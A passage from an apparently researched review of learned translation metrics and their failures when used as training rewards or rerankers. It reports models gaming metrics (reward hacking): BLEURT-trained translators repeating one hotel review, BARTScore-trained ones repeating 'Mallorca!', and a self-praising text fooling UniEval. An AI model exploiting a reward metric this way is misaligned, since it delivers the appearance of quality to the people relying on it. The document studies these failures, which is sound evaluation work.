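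BLEU has the same weakness in this example. Four of the five words in the negated sentence occur in the reference, compared with two of the four in the paraphrase.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that weights each word by the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences containing it, so rare words count more. Since "not" is common, this weighting would usually make a missing or added negation affect the score even less.

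Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues average the score over a million random pairs of sentences to get a baseline $b$, then rescale each score to $(F_1-b)/(1-b)$. A rescaled score of zero means two sentences are about as similar as an unrelated pair. Rescaling spreads the scores out without changing their order. With a baseline of 0.80, the negated sentence would score 0.58 and the paraphrase 0.49.

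### How BARTScore and BLEURT differ

BARTScore has no matching step. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, defined it as the log-probability that BART assigns to one text $y$ given another text $x$. In practice it is an average over the $L$ tokens of $y$:

$$\text{BARTScore}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

BARTScore has four versions, which differ in the choice of $x$ and $y$. Faithfulness is the probability of the output given the source, precision is the probability of the output given the reference, and recall is the probability of the reference given the output. The F version averages precision and recall. Yuan and colleagues reported that BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 tests.

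BARTScore averages token log-probabilities, so when BART calculates the probability of a system's output, the system can raise its score by adding predictable tokens. Suppose a ten-token translation averages −2 per token. Adding 30 highly predictable tokens at −0.1 each raises the average to −0.575, even though they contribute nothing to the translation. Repeating a word is one way to make the next token predictable.

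BLEURT has no handwritten matching rule either. Sellam and colleagues expected this to help it fit human ratings more closely, and its average correlation with them on the 2017 WMT translations was higher than BERTScore's 0.768. They also expected handwritten matching to be more robust when new outputs differ from the rated ones, and their synthetic training pairs were meant to make BLEURT comparably robust. Pairs with deleted words, for instance, were meant to prepare it for empty or cut-off translations.

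### Minimum risk training

Yan and colleagues tested how these metrics behave as training targets. They first trained a standard translation model on human translations, then continued training it on one metric at a time with minimum risk training, which lowers the expected loss over 12 candidates for each source sentence. The candidates come from beam search, which looks for the translations the model considers most probable. Let $P_i$ be the model's probability for candidate $i$, $q_i$ its share of the 12 candidates' total probability, $\Delta_i$ its loss (lower for a higher metric score) and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average loss weighted by these shares. Differentiating shows what an update does:

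$$\frac{\partial\bar{\Delta}}{\partial\log P_i}=q_i\left(\Delta_i-\bar{\Delta}\right)$$

Training makes a candidate more probable if its loss is below the current average and less probable if its loss is above it. A bad translation that the metric scores too highly will therefore become more probable, but only once it appears among the model's 12 candidates.

The study covered BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, another metric trained on human ratings. The researchers trained models to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, with 1.3 to 4.3 million training pairs per language. For each run, they kept the version of the model that scored highest on the metric used to train it.

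The table gives the English-to-German results as percentage changes from the model's scores before minimum risk training. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative. The UniTE figures are for the version that takes only the output and the reference as input.

| Trained on | Steps to peak | BLEU | BERTScore | BARTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
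| BLEU | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| BARTScore | 1,950 | −100.0 | −176.8 | +92.2 | −79.8 | −574.4 | −397.1 |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | −100.0 | −107.5 | −20.3 | +15.0 | −435.0 | −423.1 |
| COMET | 550 | −14.8 | −3.0 | −0.9 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +10.9 |
| UniTE | 400 | −31.7 | −11.5 | −3.1 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +19.1 |

Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. On the test set of 3,003 sentences, the model produced one German sentence 689 times. The sentence praises a hotel's location and helpful staff, and contains the garbled word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". A version differing only in one capital letter appeared another 386 times, so the two made up 36% of the output. BLEURT gave the sentence 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was the single letter "a".

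Yan and colleagues measured the repetition by the entropy of the output, which is highest when every sentence is different. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for a test set of this size. The BLEURT-trained model's output had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as if it consisted of about 96 different sentences, each repeated equally often.

BERTScore did not share BLEURT's error. Its scores for these translations fell below zero, which suggests that Yan and colleagues used the rescaled version and that BERTScore rated the hotel reviews about as low as unrelated sentences. They say both metrics are built on BERT-type language models, so the error probably comes from how BLEURT learned to use its features.

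Training on BARTScore caused a cruder collapse. In German-to-English translation, the model's two most frequent outputs both consisted of the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times, and they appeared 141 and 137 times. When trained instead on the recall version, which scores the probability of the reference, the model learned suffixes that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the translation's score.

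Minimum risk training on BERTScore raised the score by only 0.7%, and the other metrics held steady or improved slightly. This is encouraging, but the model peaked after only 100 steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. Some bad translations might still score well, since the method only considers candidates to which the translation model already assigns high probability.

The COMET and UniTE results are harder to interpret. Training on either metric lowered BLEU but raised the score on the other, which Yan and colleagues take to mean that translations moved closer to the reference in meaning while using different words. Both metrics are built on the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa, so they may also share errors. The 689 identical hotel reviews are obviously wrong, but the study collected no human ratings, so it is impossible to say whether the COMET-trained translations were better than before.

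### Why the translations collapsed

Yan and colleagues suggest two causes. One is unevenly distributed training data. The corpus used to train the English-to-German translator contained many hotel reviews, often nearly identical, so the translator could easily produce such sentences. BLEURT's own training data came partly from the same sources, and the researchers think this may explain why it overrated these sentences. They did not test this by removing the reviews and retraining, so their explanation of the translator's behaviour is more secure than their explanation of BLEURT's.

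The other cause is how a metric computes its score. BARTScore gives high scores to probable text, and once a text starts repeating words, further repetition is highly probable. Better training data would not necessarily fix this.

The damage also depended on the translation direction. This table shows the percentage by which each training run raised its own metric and changed BLEU.

| Direction | BERTScore gain | BLEU change | BARTScore gain | BLEU change | BLEURT gain | BLEU change |
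|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.7 | +0.7 | 92.2 | −100.0 | 15.0 | −100.0 |
| English to Chinese | 0.9 | +0.3 | 88.9 | −100.0 | 29.0 | −96.8 |
| English to Finnish | 0.4 | −0.7 | 83.1 | −100.0 | 2.2 | −51.2 |
| German to English | 0.1 | 0.0 | 39.0 | −99.7 | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| Chinese to English | 0.8 | +0.4 | 37.3 | −98.0 | 1.7 | −7.1 |
| Finnish to English | 0.1 | −1.8 | 1.2 | −7.9 | 0.3 | −3.7 |

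Training on BLEURT caused a collapse only when the translator wrote in German or Chinese, though it also seriously damaged translations into Finnish. In translations into English, BLEURT scores rose by less than 2%, and COMET and UniTE scores rose too. Pang and colleagues' German-to-English experiment had a similarly mild result, with slightly higher BLEURT scores and more repetition in long passages. Yan and colleagues don't explain why the results differed by language, but BLEURT may have learned from more and better English data, since its designers originally built it for English.

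BARTScore failed in five of the six translation directions. The researchers used its F version for translations into English and its faithfulness version for the rest, so the figures for the two groups are not directly comparable. They also stopped each run when the metric peaked, which for Finnish to English was after 550 steps, before any collapse.

### Restoring attention to individual words

A metric that gives one number for a whole sentence can reward a translation that ignores its details. Yan and colleagues therefore mixed minimum risk training with the ordinary training loss:

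$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$, is the negative log-likelihood of the reference translation, which grows whenever the model gives one of the reference's words a low probability. A model that outputs a hotel review for every source sentence would give most of those words a very low probability, so its loss on this term would be high.

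They tried this with BLEURT on English-to-German translation. Increasing the share of the ordinary loss eliminated the fall in the other metrics. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed level while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. Stopping the pure BLEURT run before its collapse gave larger gains on those three metrics, but BLEU and BERTScore fell. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore together also removed the repeated sentences.

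### Stress tests with deliberate errors

Training reveals only the errors in a metric that a particular model happens to exploit. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for errors directly by damaging human-written texts in a controlled way and checking whether each metric's score fell. Their data included 1,000 German-to-English translations and 100 news summaries, each with ten further human summaries as references.

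BERTScore failed to penalise summaries when He and colleagues cut off their ends. Precision rose as more text was removed, which offset the fall in recall and kept F1 from decreasing. They suggest this happens because different summaries of the same article agree more at the beginning than at the end. Suppose a summary has three equally long sentences with average match scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Deleting the last sentence raises precision from 0.80 to 0.85. If recall falls from 0.80 to 0.76, F1 stays at about 0.80 even though a third of the summary is missing.

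ROUGE, a fixed formula, failed the same test, but BERTScore passed it on single-sentence translations. There, the two human translations were so similar that a missing ending made an obvious difference.

The researchers ran two further tests. In one, they submitted the whole source text in place of a summary or translation, and in the other, they repeated the last four tokens of a text up to 30 times. The BARTScore figures are for a version trained on news summaries.

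| Test | Metric | Human text | Damaged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article copied as its own summary | BERTScore recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Article copied as its own summary | BERTScore precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
| Article copied as its own summary | BERTScore F1 | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Article copied as its own summary | BARTScore faithfulness | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| German source submitted as the translation | COMET without a reference | 0.114 | 0.126 |
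| German source submitted as the translation | COMET with a reference | 0.531 | −0.079 |
| Ending of a translation repeated 30 times | BARTScore F | −2.168 | −1.652 |
| Ending of a translation repeated 30 times | BLEURT | 0.716 | 0.689 |

Copying the article raises BERTScore's recall, since a full article contains a match for almost anything in a summary, but it lowers precision and therefore F1. A developer who trained on recall alone would reward copying. BARTScore gave both the copied article and the repeated ending higher scores than the original, as with the "Mallorca!" translations. BLEURT scored repetition below the original, but 10 repeats scored 0.666 and 30 scored higher, so a model that had already begun to repeat itself would raise its score by continuing.

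BERTScore passed the test in which the researchers negated some of the sentences. But passing only required the score to fall, so a small drop like the one in the invented drug example would count.

To find errors they hadn't thought of, He and colleagues ran an automatic search against BERTScore. At each step, it tried deleting each token or replacing it with one of 16 alternatives, then kept the change that BERTScore penalised least. The other metrics fell sharply while BERTScore barely moved. Some edits raised it. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" added 0.28%, and changing "he" to "they" added 0.17%. A reader might well miss these factual or grammatical errors. But when the researchers turned them into general rules, such as swapping pronouns throughout the test set, BERTScore penalised the errors overall. The search could exploit the metric by tailoring its edits to each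 sentence, but a translation model would need a pattern that raises the score across many sentences.

Other learned metrics had larger holes:

- UniEval asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary. A text that merely announced that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary scored 0.905, compared with 0.864 for the human summaries. ROUGE fell from 0.286 to 0.126 on the same text.
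- MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, much as FID does for images. With features from the language model GPT-2, ten random tokens at the start of each text lowered the score by 1.3%, while ten at the end lowered it by 99.4%. With RoBERTa's features, errors at the start lowered it by 96.1%.
- BARTScore's faithfulness version favoured summaries by models related to the one computing the score. A large BART gave −0.278 to its own kind of summary and −0.389 to those of a rival model, T5. A version of the metric built on that T5 model reversed the preference, with −0.226 for its own and −0.344 for the large BART's.

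BLEU passed all the translation tests, even though it agrees less with human ratings than the learned metrics do. He et al. therefore treat such tests as a supplement to correlation with human ratings.

### Training on BERT-based rewards

Two studies are partly relevant to the claim that BERTScore is a poor training target, but neither shows BERTScore rising while quality falls. In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) trained a small model to write sentences with no source or prompt. Their reward compared BERT's vector for each generated word with typical vectors for that word in 500,000 sentences from books. Training on this reward alone produced repeated punctuation and common words such as articles, so they weighted it at 25% and BLEU at 75%.

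The outputs still collapsed into a few templates, mostly short lines of dialogue. Direct speech appeared in 40% of the training sentences and 95% of the model's. Training on the BLEU reward alone gave 99%, so BERT's vectors were not the main cause. Schmidt and Hofmann blame the reinforcement learning method, which tends to concentrate on a few successful outputs. Unlike BERTScore, their reward also only required a sentence to resemble something in the corpus, so the same line of dialogue could score well every time. BERTScore compares each output with a particular reference, and a stock phrase will match few references. In an independent check with GPT-2, the templates appeared almost as natural as real sentences, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model) of 118 compared with 111.

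More recently, Zhao, He and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a short text from a single internal vector that a language model had computed while reading it (*Faithful Activation Verbalization*, September 2026). They sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. They compared scoring by BERTScore with scoring by a language-model judge, which checked whether a question about the text's gist or one of its details could be answered from the reconstruction.

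| Trained on | BERTScore | Gist accuracy | Detail accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Gist judge | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail judge | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore left BERTScore itself almost unchanged and slightly lowered both kinds of accuracy, by 0.007 and 0.003. These drops may be due to chance, because the gains from Zhao and colleagues' main training method, which used a different reward, varied by about 0.01 across five random seeds.

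The large gains in the judges' scores are more informative, because BERTScore fell even as questions could be answered better from the reconstructions. But the same judge supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the gains may partly come from exploiting the judge. The fall in BERTScore may also reflect a real loss, since the model trained on gist recovered fewer exact names and numbers, and 3.1% of its outputs were highly repetitive, up from 0.8%.

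### Exploitable or uninformative?

The evidence that training can exploit BERTScore is weak. The search by He and colleagues shows that outputs with wrong numbers and high scores exist, and the truncation test shows that a summariser could drop its endings without lowering its score. But neither minimum risk training nor preference training led a model to such outputs on a large scale. There is stronger evidence that BERTScore often fails to distinguish the better of two similar outputs, which leaves little signal for training.

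Training on a learned metric can still help when the model starts with clear faults. In *BERTTune*, Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021) trained translation models on BERTScore's gradient, replacing each discrete word choice with a soft prediction to keep the calculation differentiable. Across four language pairs, BERTScore rose by up to 0.76 points and BLEU by up to 0.58. The gains are small, but the metrics improved together, as they did in Yan and colleagues' English-to-German run.

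None of these training studies used human ratings, and all of them applied limited optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning on modern language models can apply much more, and developers do use BERTScore as a reward in it. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) included it as a baseline reward but noted that metrics of this type agree poorly with human preferences on long answers. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses it as one of four rewards for in-character dialogue, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

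The role-playing system also rescales each reward within a group of sampled answers by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps one reward from dominating, but it magnifies small differences. Four answers with BERTScores of 0.900, 0.902, 0.904 and 0.906 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values they would get if they had scored 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. If the small differences are mostly error, training pushes the model strongly in an arbitrary direction, and an error that recurs in the same direction could accumulate over many updates.

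## Choosing translations with COMET, MetricX and CometKiwi

The minimum risk training experiments used a metric to train the translator, but developers more often use one to choose among a translator's outputs. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Quit While You're Ahead* that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT competitions used such reranking, either to produce their translations or to build training data. Because reranking doesn't change the translator's weights, most of the chosen translations are fluent. Their metric scores rise a great deal, but human raters only sometimes see an improvement.

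### How the three metrics work

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, encode the source, the translation and the reference separately with XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in many languages. They then average the token vectors of each text into one sentence vector. With $s$, $h$ and $r$ as the vectors for source, translation and reference, a small network receives

$$[\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

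where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and returns a score. Training fits this score to human ratings, as with BLEURT. The raw source vector is missing because adding it barely improved agreement with people. The first versions learned from the amount of editing a translation needed, from pairwise rankings, or from MQM annotations of only 12,000 translations. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) added a version trained on direct assessments. Averaging the token vectors may make a single wrong digit easy to miss, since most of the sentence stays the same.

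MetricX joins the texts into one labelled input, so its network can compare them word by word. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) built the 2024 version on mT5, a multilingual language model with 13 billion parameters. The metric predicts an MQM error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better. They trained it first on direct assessments, which cover nearly 50 language pairs, and then mainly on MQM ratings, which are better but cover only four. Including some direct assessments in the second stage kept performance on the other languages from deteriorating. Some training examples included only the source, some only the reference and some both, so the model can also estimate quality without a reference. For the 2025 version, Juraska and colleagues labelled each example with its rating type so that one model could learn both types.

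The team also tested whether MetricX-24 scored deliberately damaged translations below the originals. This table gives the share of pairs it ordered correctly.

| Damage | Only MQM ratings in the second stage | Direct assessments and synthetic examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 51.4% | 97.3% |
| Fluent but unrelated text | 81.0% | 98.7% |
| Missing sentence or ending | 68.8% | 96.3% |
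| Whole translation repeated | 87.6% | 99.4% |
| Missing final punctuation | 83.7% | 82.4% |

Training on synthetic examples fixed most of the faults those examples covered, but not missing punctuation. The test items were made the same way as the training examples, so the high scores don't show that the metric can detect other kinds of damage.

Rei and colleagues trained CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, to mark individual words as well as score the sentence, and this improved its results. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (2023) kept the design but used more data and larger language models, and raised the metric's correlation with human ratings by up to 10 points.

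### QE reranking and MBR decoding

QE reranking keeps whichever of $N$ sampled translations a quality estimator such as CometKiwi scores highest. MBR decoding instead uses a metric that needs a reference, such as COMET, and lets the candidates stand in for the missing human translation:

1. Sample $N$ candidates.
2. Score every candidate against each of the others as if the other were the reference.
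3. Average each candidate's scores and keep the candidate with the highest average.

With $u(x,h,h')$ as the metric's score for candidate $h$ given source $x$ and stand-in reference $h'$, and $C$ as the set of candidates, the winner is

$$\hat{y}=\underset{h\in C}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h')$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding relies on the translation model usually being roughly right, so a candidate that resembles many others is probably good. It needs about $N^2$ scores for $N$ candidates (a million for 1,000 candidates), while QE reranking needs $N$.

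Suppose a translator produces three English versions of a French sentence about a train that leaves at 18:00:

- A: "The train leaves at 6 p.m."
- B: "The train is departing at 6 p.m."
- C: "The train departs at 8 p.m."

The scores below are invented. The formula includes each candidate's comparison with itself, which scores 1 here.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
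| A | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.923 |
| B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.920 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.937 |

C wins even though it has the wrong time and A and B have the right one, because its wording lies between theirs. If the metric took off another 0.10 for a wrong time, C's average would fall to 0.870 and A would win with 0.890. A quality estimator would instead score each version against the French sentence alone. If it gave A 0.84, B 0.82 and C 0.79, A would win.

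Metrics can become unreliable even when selection moves the output distribution by only a few nats of KL divergence. Choosing the best of 128 candidates moves it by about 3.9 nats, and choosing the best of 1,024 moves it by about 5.9.

### Wrong numbers and names

MBR decoding can also be used to test the metric. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) sampled 100 translations of each sentence in the WMT 2021 German–English and English–German test sets, then compared the translations selected using different metrics. With COMET, the selected translation sometimes had a wrong number or name even though most of the samples had it right. One translation said a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970, and another misspelled President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene".

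They counted such errors by checking the numbers in each chosen translation against the source and the names of people against the reference. The table gives F1 scores, and the baseline is beam search without reranking.

| Method | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
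| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, trained on direct assessments | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET, trained on MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with COMET, retrained on synthetic errors | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The automatic matching flagged some correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so the researchers checked the mismatched numbers by hand. They found errors in 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 7.2% with the first COMET version and 16.6% with the version trained on MQM expert ratings. Training on expert ratings therefore didn't make the metric safer to optimise in this respect.

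They then altered one detail at a time in a human translation and measured how far its average COMET score fell. It fell by 0.037 when they changed a number, 0.068 when they changed a name and 0.232 when they changed an ordinary noun. When they used two human references instead of the 100 samples, and altered beam-search translations instead of human ones, the drops grew to 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360. Using poor samples as references therefore explains only part of the weakness.

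COMET detects wrong numbers to some extent. In an earlier WMT test, it usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. But candidates in reranking rarely differ only in a number, so the penalty for a wrong number has to outweigh the effect of all the differences in wording, as in the train example. COMET's penalty was often too small to do this.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried the obvious remedy, training COMET on such errors. They added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to roughly 640,000 ordinary examples, and lowered the ratings of the altered translations by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The largest penalty worked best. For several kinds of error, COMET became more sensitive to numbers and names than to nouns, but it remained much less sensitive to a substituted digit. Reranking improved in all four columns of the table (last row), but in each column at least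 one of the two fixed formulas still did better.

They suspect that XLM-RoBERTa learns nearly the same representation for different numbers and for different rare names, which may be hard to undo in later training. The retrained versions' average correlation with human ratings of whole systems was within 0.006 of the original's, so the change would barely have shown up in ordinary validation.

### When human raters preferred MBR

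The first human evaluation of MBR decoding with neural metrics was favourable. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, sampled 1,000 candidates per sentence from a translator with 375 million parameters. Professional translators then marked errors in the output under MQM. These are the English-to-German results:

| Method | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM error score (lower is better) |
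|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Both BLEURT versions significantly reduced errors compared with beam search. With version 0.2, major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98 and major omissions from 18 to 7. The drop in BLEU was misleading because the chosen translations used less predictable wording that matched the reference less often. Selecting with YiSi, which compares token vectors much as BERTScore does, produced translations close to the beam search output, and raters scored them worse.

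BLEURT still exaggerated the improvement. It scored the translations chosen with version 0.2 above the human translation, although raters gave them an error score more than four times as high. From German into English, raters also gave the BLEURT-chosen translations a lower error score than beam search output (0.27 compared with 0.35), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The gain in human ratings depended on a good translation model. With the larger model, MBR decoding raised professional translators' ratings from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of 93 million parameters, the ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55, even though BLEURT rose from 69.7 to 70.5.

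QE reranking did worse even with the larger model. Two reference-free versions of COMET, the best estimators in the WMT competitions of 2020 and 2021, chose translations that raters scored at 4.05 and 3.44, both below beam search. Some of these translations were unrelated to the source. The researchers point out that MBR decoding guards against this by penalising candidates that differ from the rest, whereas a quality estimator scores each one alone.

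### When raters saw no gain

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) reported a less favourable result in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 samples per source and chose among them with metrics including MetricX, COMET and the larger versions of CometKiwi. Annotators then gave MQM ratings to 400 segments in each of six language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the translation model always takes the most probable next token.

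MBR decoding with MetricX cut MetricX's predicted error score from 1.58 to 0.66, a fall of 58%. But BLEU dropped from 26.4 to 18.1, and the annotators found no improvement in quality over greedy decoding.

Kovacs and colleagues found that other neural metrics also overrated these translations compared with people, a form of metric interference, so evaluating with a different neural metric may not reveal the problem. The fall in BLEU is also inconclusive, because BLEU fell by 31% here and by 26% in the 2021 experiment with BLEURT 0.2, where raters did see an improvement.

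Combining metrics worked better. Scores on different scales can't simply be averaged, so the researchers had each metric rank the candidates and averaged the ranks. With $K$ metrics, the winner is

$$\hat{y}=\underset{h\in C}{\arg\min}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{rank}_k(h)$$

Suppose one metric ranks a translation first out of 128 and two others rank it 60th. Its average rank is about 40, so it loses to a translation that all three rank fifth. Averaging the ranks stops a translation from winning because of one metric's error, but it can still win because of an error that most of the metrics share.

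Human raters scored the translations chosen this way higher than those from greedy decoding. The 128 samples must therefore have contained better translations than the greedy one, and selecting by MetricX alone picked too few of them.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the baseline explain some of the disagreement between studies. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, reported much larger gains than either earlier study. They sampled up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 language models of five sizes and chose among them with CometKiwi. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments for each model on a scale from 0 to 100.

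| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference translations scored 73.5. The improvements are real, but the baseline was a single random sample, which can contain mistakes that greedy decoding would avoid. Some of the gain probably comes from avoiding those mistakes. The study didn't include greedy decoding, so it doesn't show how much.

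Gains also depend on the quality of the starting translations. The two smallest models gained the most, and the largest gained the least. A weak model's candidates differ in obvious ways, so even a rough metric can rank them. Agrawal and colleagues found that metric scores match human judgements much less closely when the candidates are all good translations of the same source, as a strong model's are. This may be why MetricX alone brought no gain in the 2024 study, while BLEURT did in 2021 with an older, smaller translation model.

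If the translator is too weak, however, reranking can make its output worse. Tan and colleagues found this when translating from English into Icelandic, which the Qwen models handle poorly. As the number of candidates grew, BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest. In one example, a single sample was nonsensical Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi. The best of 256 was partly Chinese and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80.

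The Chinese text is a reasonable translation of the English but in the wrong language, and CometKiwi can't determine from either text which language the user wanted. This can't fully explain why CometKiwi's scores rose with the number of candidates, because scores from the neural metrics that had an Icelandic reference also rose steadily.

Chen and colleagues provide evidence that too many candidates can do harm even with good translators. To save computing time, they generated candidates eight at a time and stopped once the best reranking score settled, sometimes after as few as 32. They compared this with always generating 512. The table shows QE reranking with CometKiwi on WMT's 2024 test sets. The last column gives scores from a language-model judge that marks errors, with scores closer to zero being better.

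| Translator | Candidates | CometKiwi | chrF++ | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Early stop | 0.807 | 40.7 | −8.10 |
| Qwen3 | 512 | 0.822 | 39.6 | −7.91 |
| TranslateGemma | Early stop | 0.830 | 44.6 | −2.98 |
| TranslateGemma | 512 | 0.838 | 43.6 | −3.12 |
| Hy-MT2 | Early stop | 0.829 | 48.8 | −2.03 |
| Hy-MT2 | 512 | 0.837 | 47.7 | −2.37 |

The full set raised CometKiwi and lowered chrF++ for all three translators. The judge's score improved for Qwen3, a general-purpose model, but worsened for the two specialised translators. This looks like mild over-optimisation, although MetricX improved slightly for the first two translators and stayed level for the third, and no humans rated the output.

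MBR decoding with COMET showed no such conflict. For the two specialised translators, chrF++ and the judge's score hardly changed between early stopping and 512 candidates. This fits the 2021 finding that comparing candidates with one another protects against selecting strange translations.

### Pairwise comparison at WMT26

A newer approach replaces the metric with a language model that compares two translations at a time. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used it for all 23 translation directions in that year's competition. Their system works as follows:

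1. Ask Gemini 3.5 Flash for a translation, then ask it seven times to improve on its latest version, which gives eight candidates. Do the same with GPT-5.4.
2. Within each set of eight, have Gemini 3.5 Flash compare every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.
3. Keep the candidate with the most points in each set.
4. Compare each set's winner with the candidates in the other set, and submit the one with more points overall.

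If $S_{ij}$ is the result for candidate $i$ when it comes first and $j$ second, its points within a set are

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{j\neq i}S_{ij}-\sum_{j\neq i}S_{ji}$$

Swapping the order matters because judges often favour the translation in a particular position. In the team's English-to-Chinese test, the verdict changed with the order in 13.5% of comparisons for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 51.4% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the two verdicts contradict each other, they cancel out.

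For that test, the team took about 200 paragraph-length texts in each of two language pairs from WMT's 2025 human evaluation and sampled eight translations of each text from different systems. Kendall's tau measures agreement with the human ranking, from −100 for a reversed order to 100 for the same order. Random guessing would pick the best of eight translations 12.5% of the time.

| Method | Tau, English–Chinese | Best found | Tau, English–Russian | Best found |
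|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, pairwise | 22.4 | 20.2% | 30.6 | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, pairwise | 16.7 | 21.7% | 22.4 | 29.5% |
| MetricX-24 (largest version) | 2.3 | 18.2% | 6.4 | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.6 | 15.2% | 2.2 | 11.0% |

The judges ranked translations much better than the metrics did. The best metric, the largest CometKiwi, reached only 5.2 and 8.6. But Gemini was only two percentage points better than MetricX at picking the single best Chinese translation.

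This comparison may understate how well the metrics work. Some systems in the 2025 competition had already used metrics like these in training or to choose their outputs, so the remaining differences are ones the metrics can't detect. The same problem would arise for pairwise judges if developers began optimising for them. The test also covers translations from many systems, whereas the submission involved choosing among successive revisions by one model, which are probably more alike.

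Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge, also wrote half of the candidates. Any preference for its own style would matter little when it compared its own candidates, but could decide the final comparison with GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues didn't report human ratings of the finished translations, so their test is better evidence that the judge can rank other systems' work than that its final choices were good.

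## Quality estimators as training rewards and their effect on translation rankings

Developers can use a quality estimator's scores to choose among a translation model's outputs, as in reranking, or to train the model itself. Training this way requires only source-language text, not human translations, so it suits languages with few existing translations. But the estimator's errors then affect how the model translates, and the trained model may rank higher on automatic metrics than it would with human raters.

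### Learning from the top-scoring translation

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, tested a simple form of this training called RAFT:

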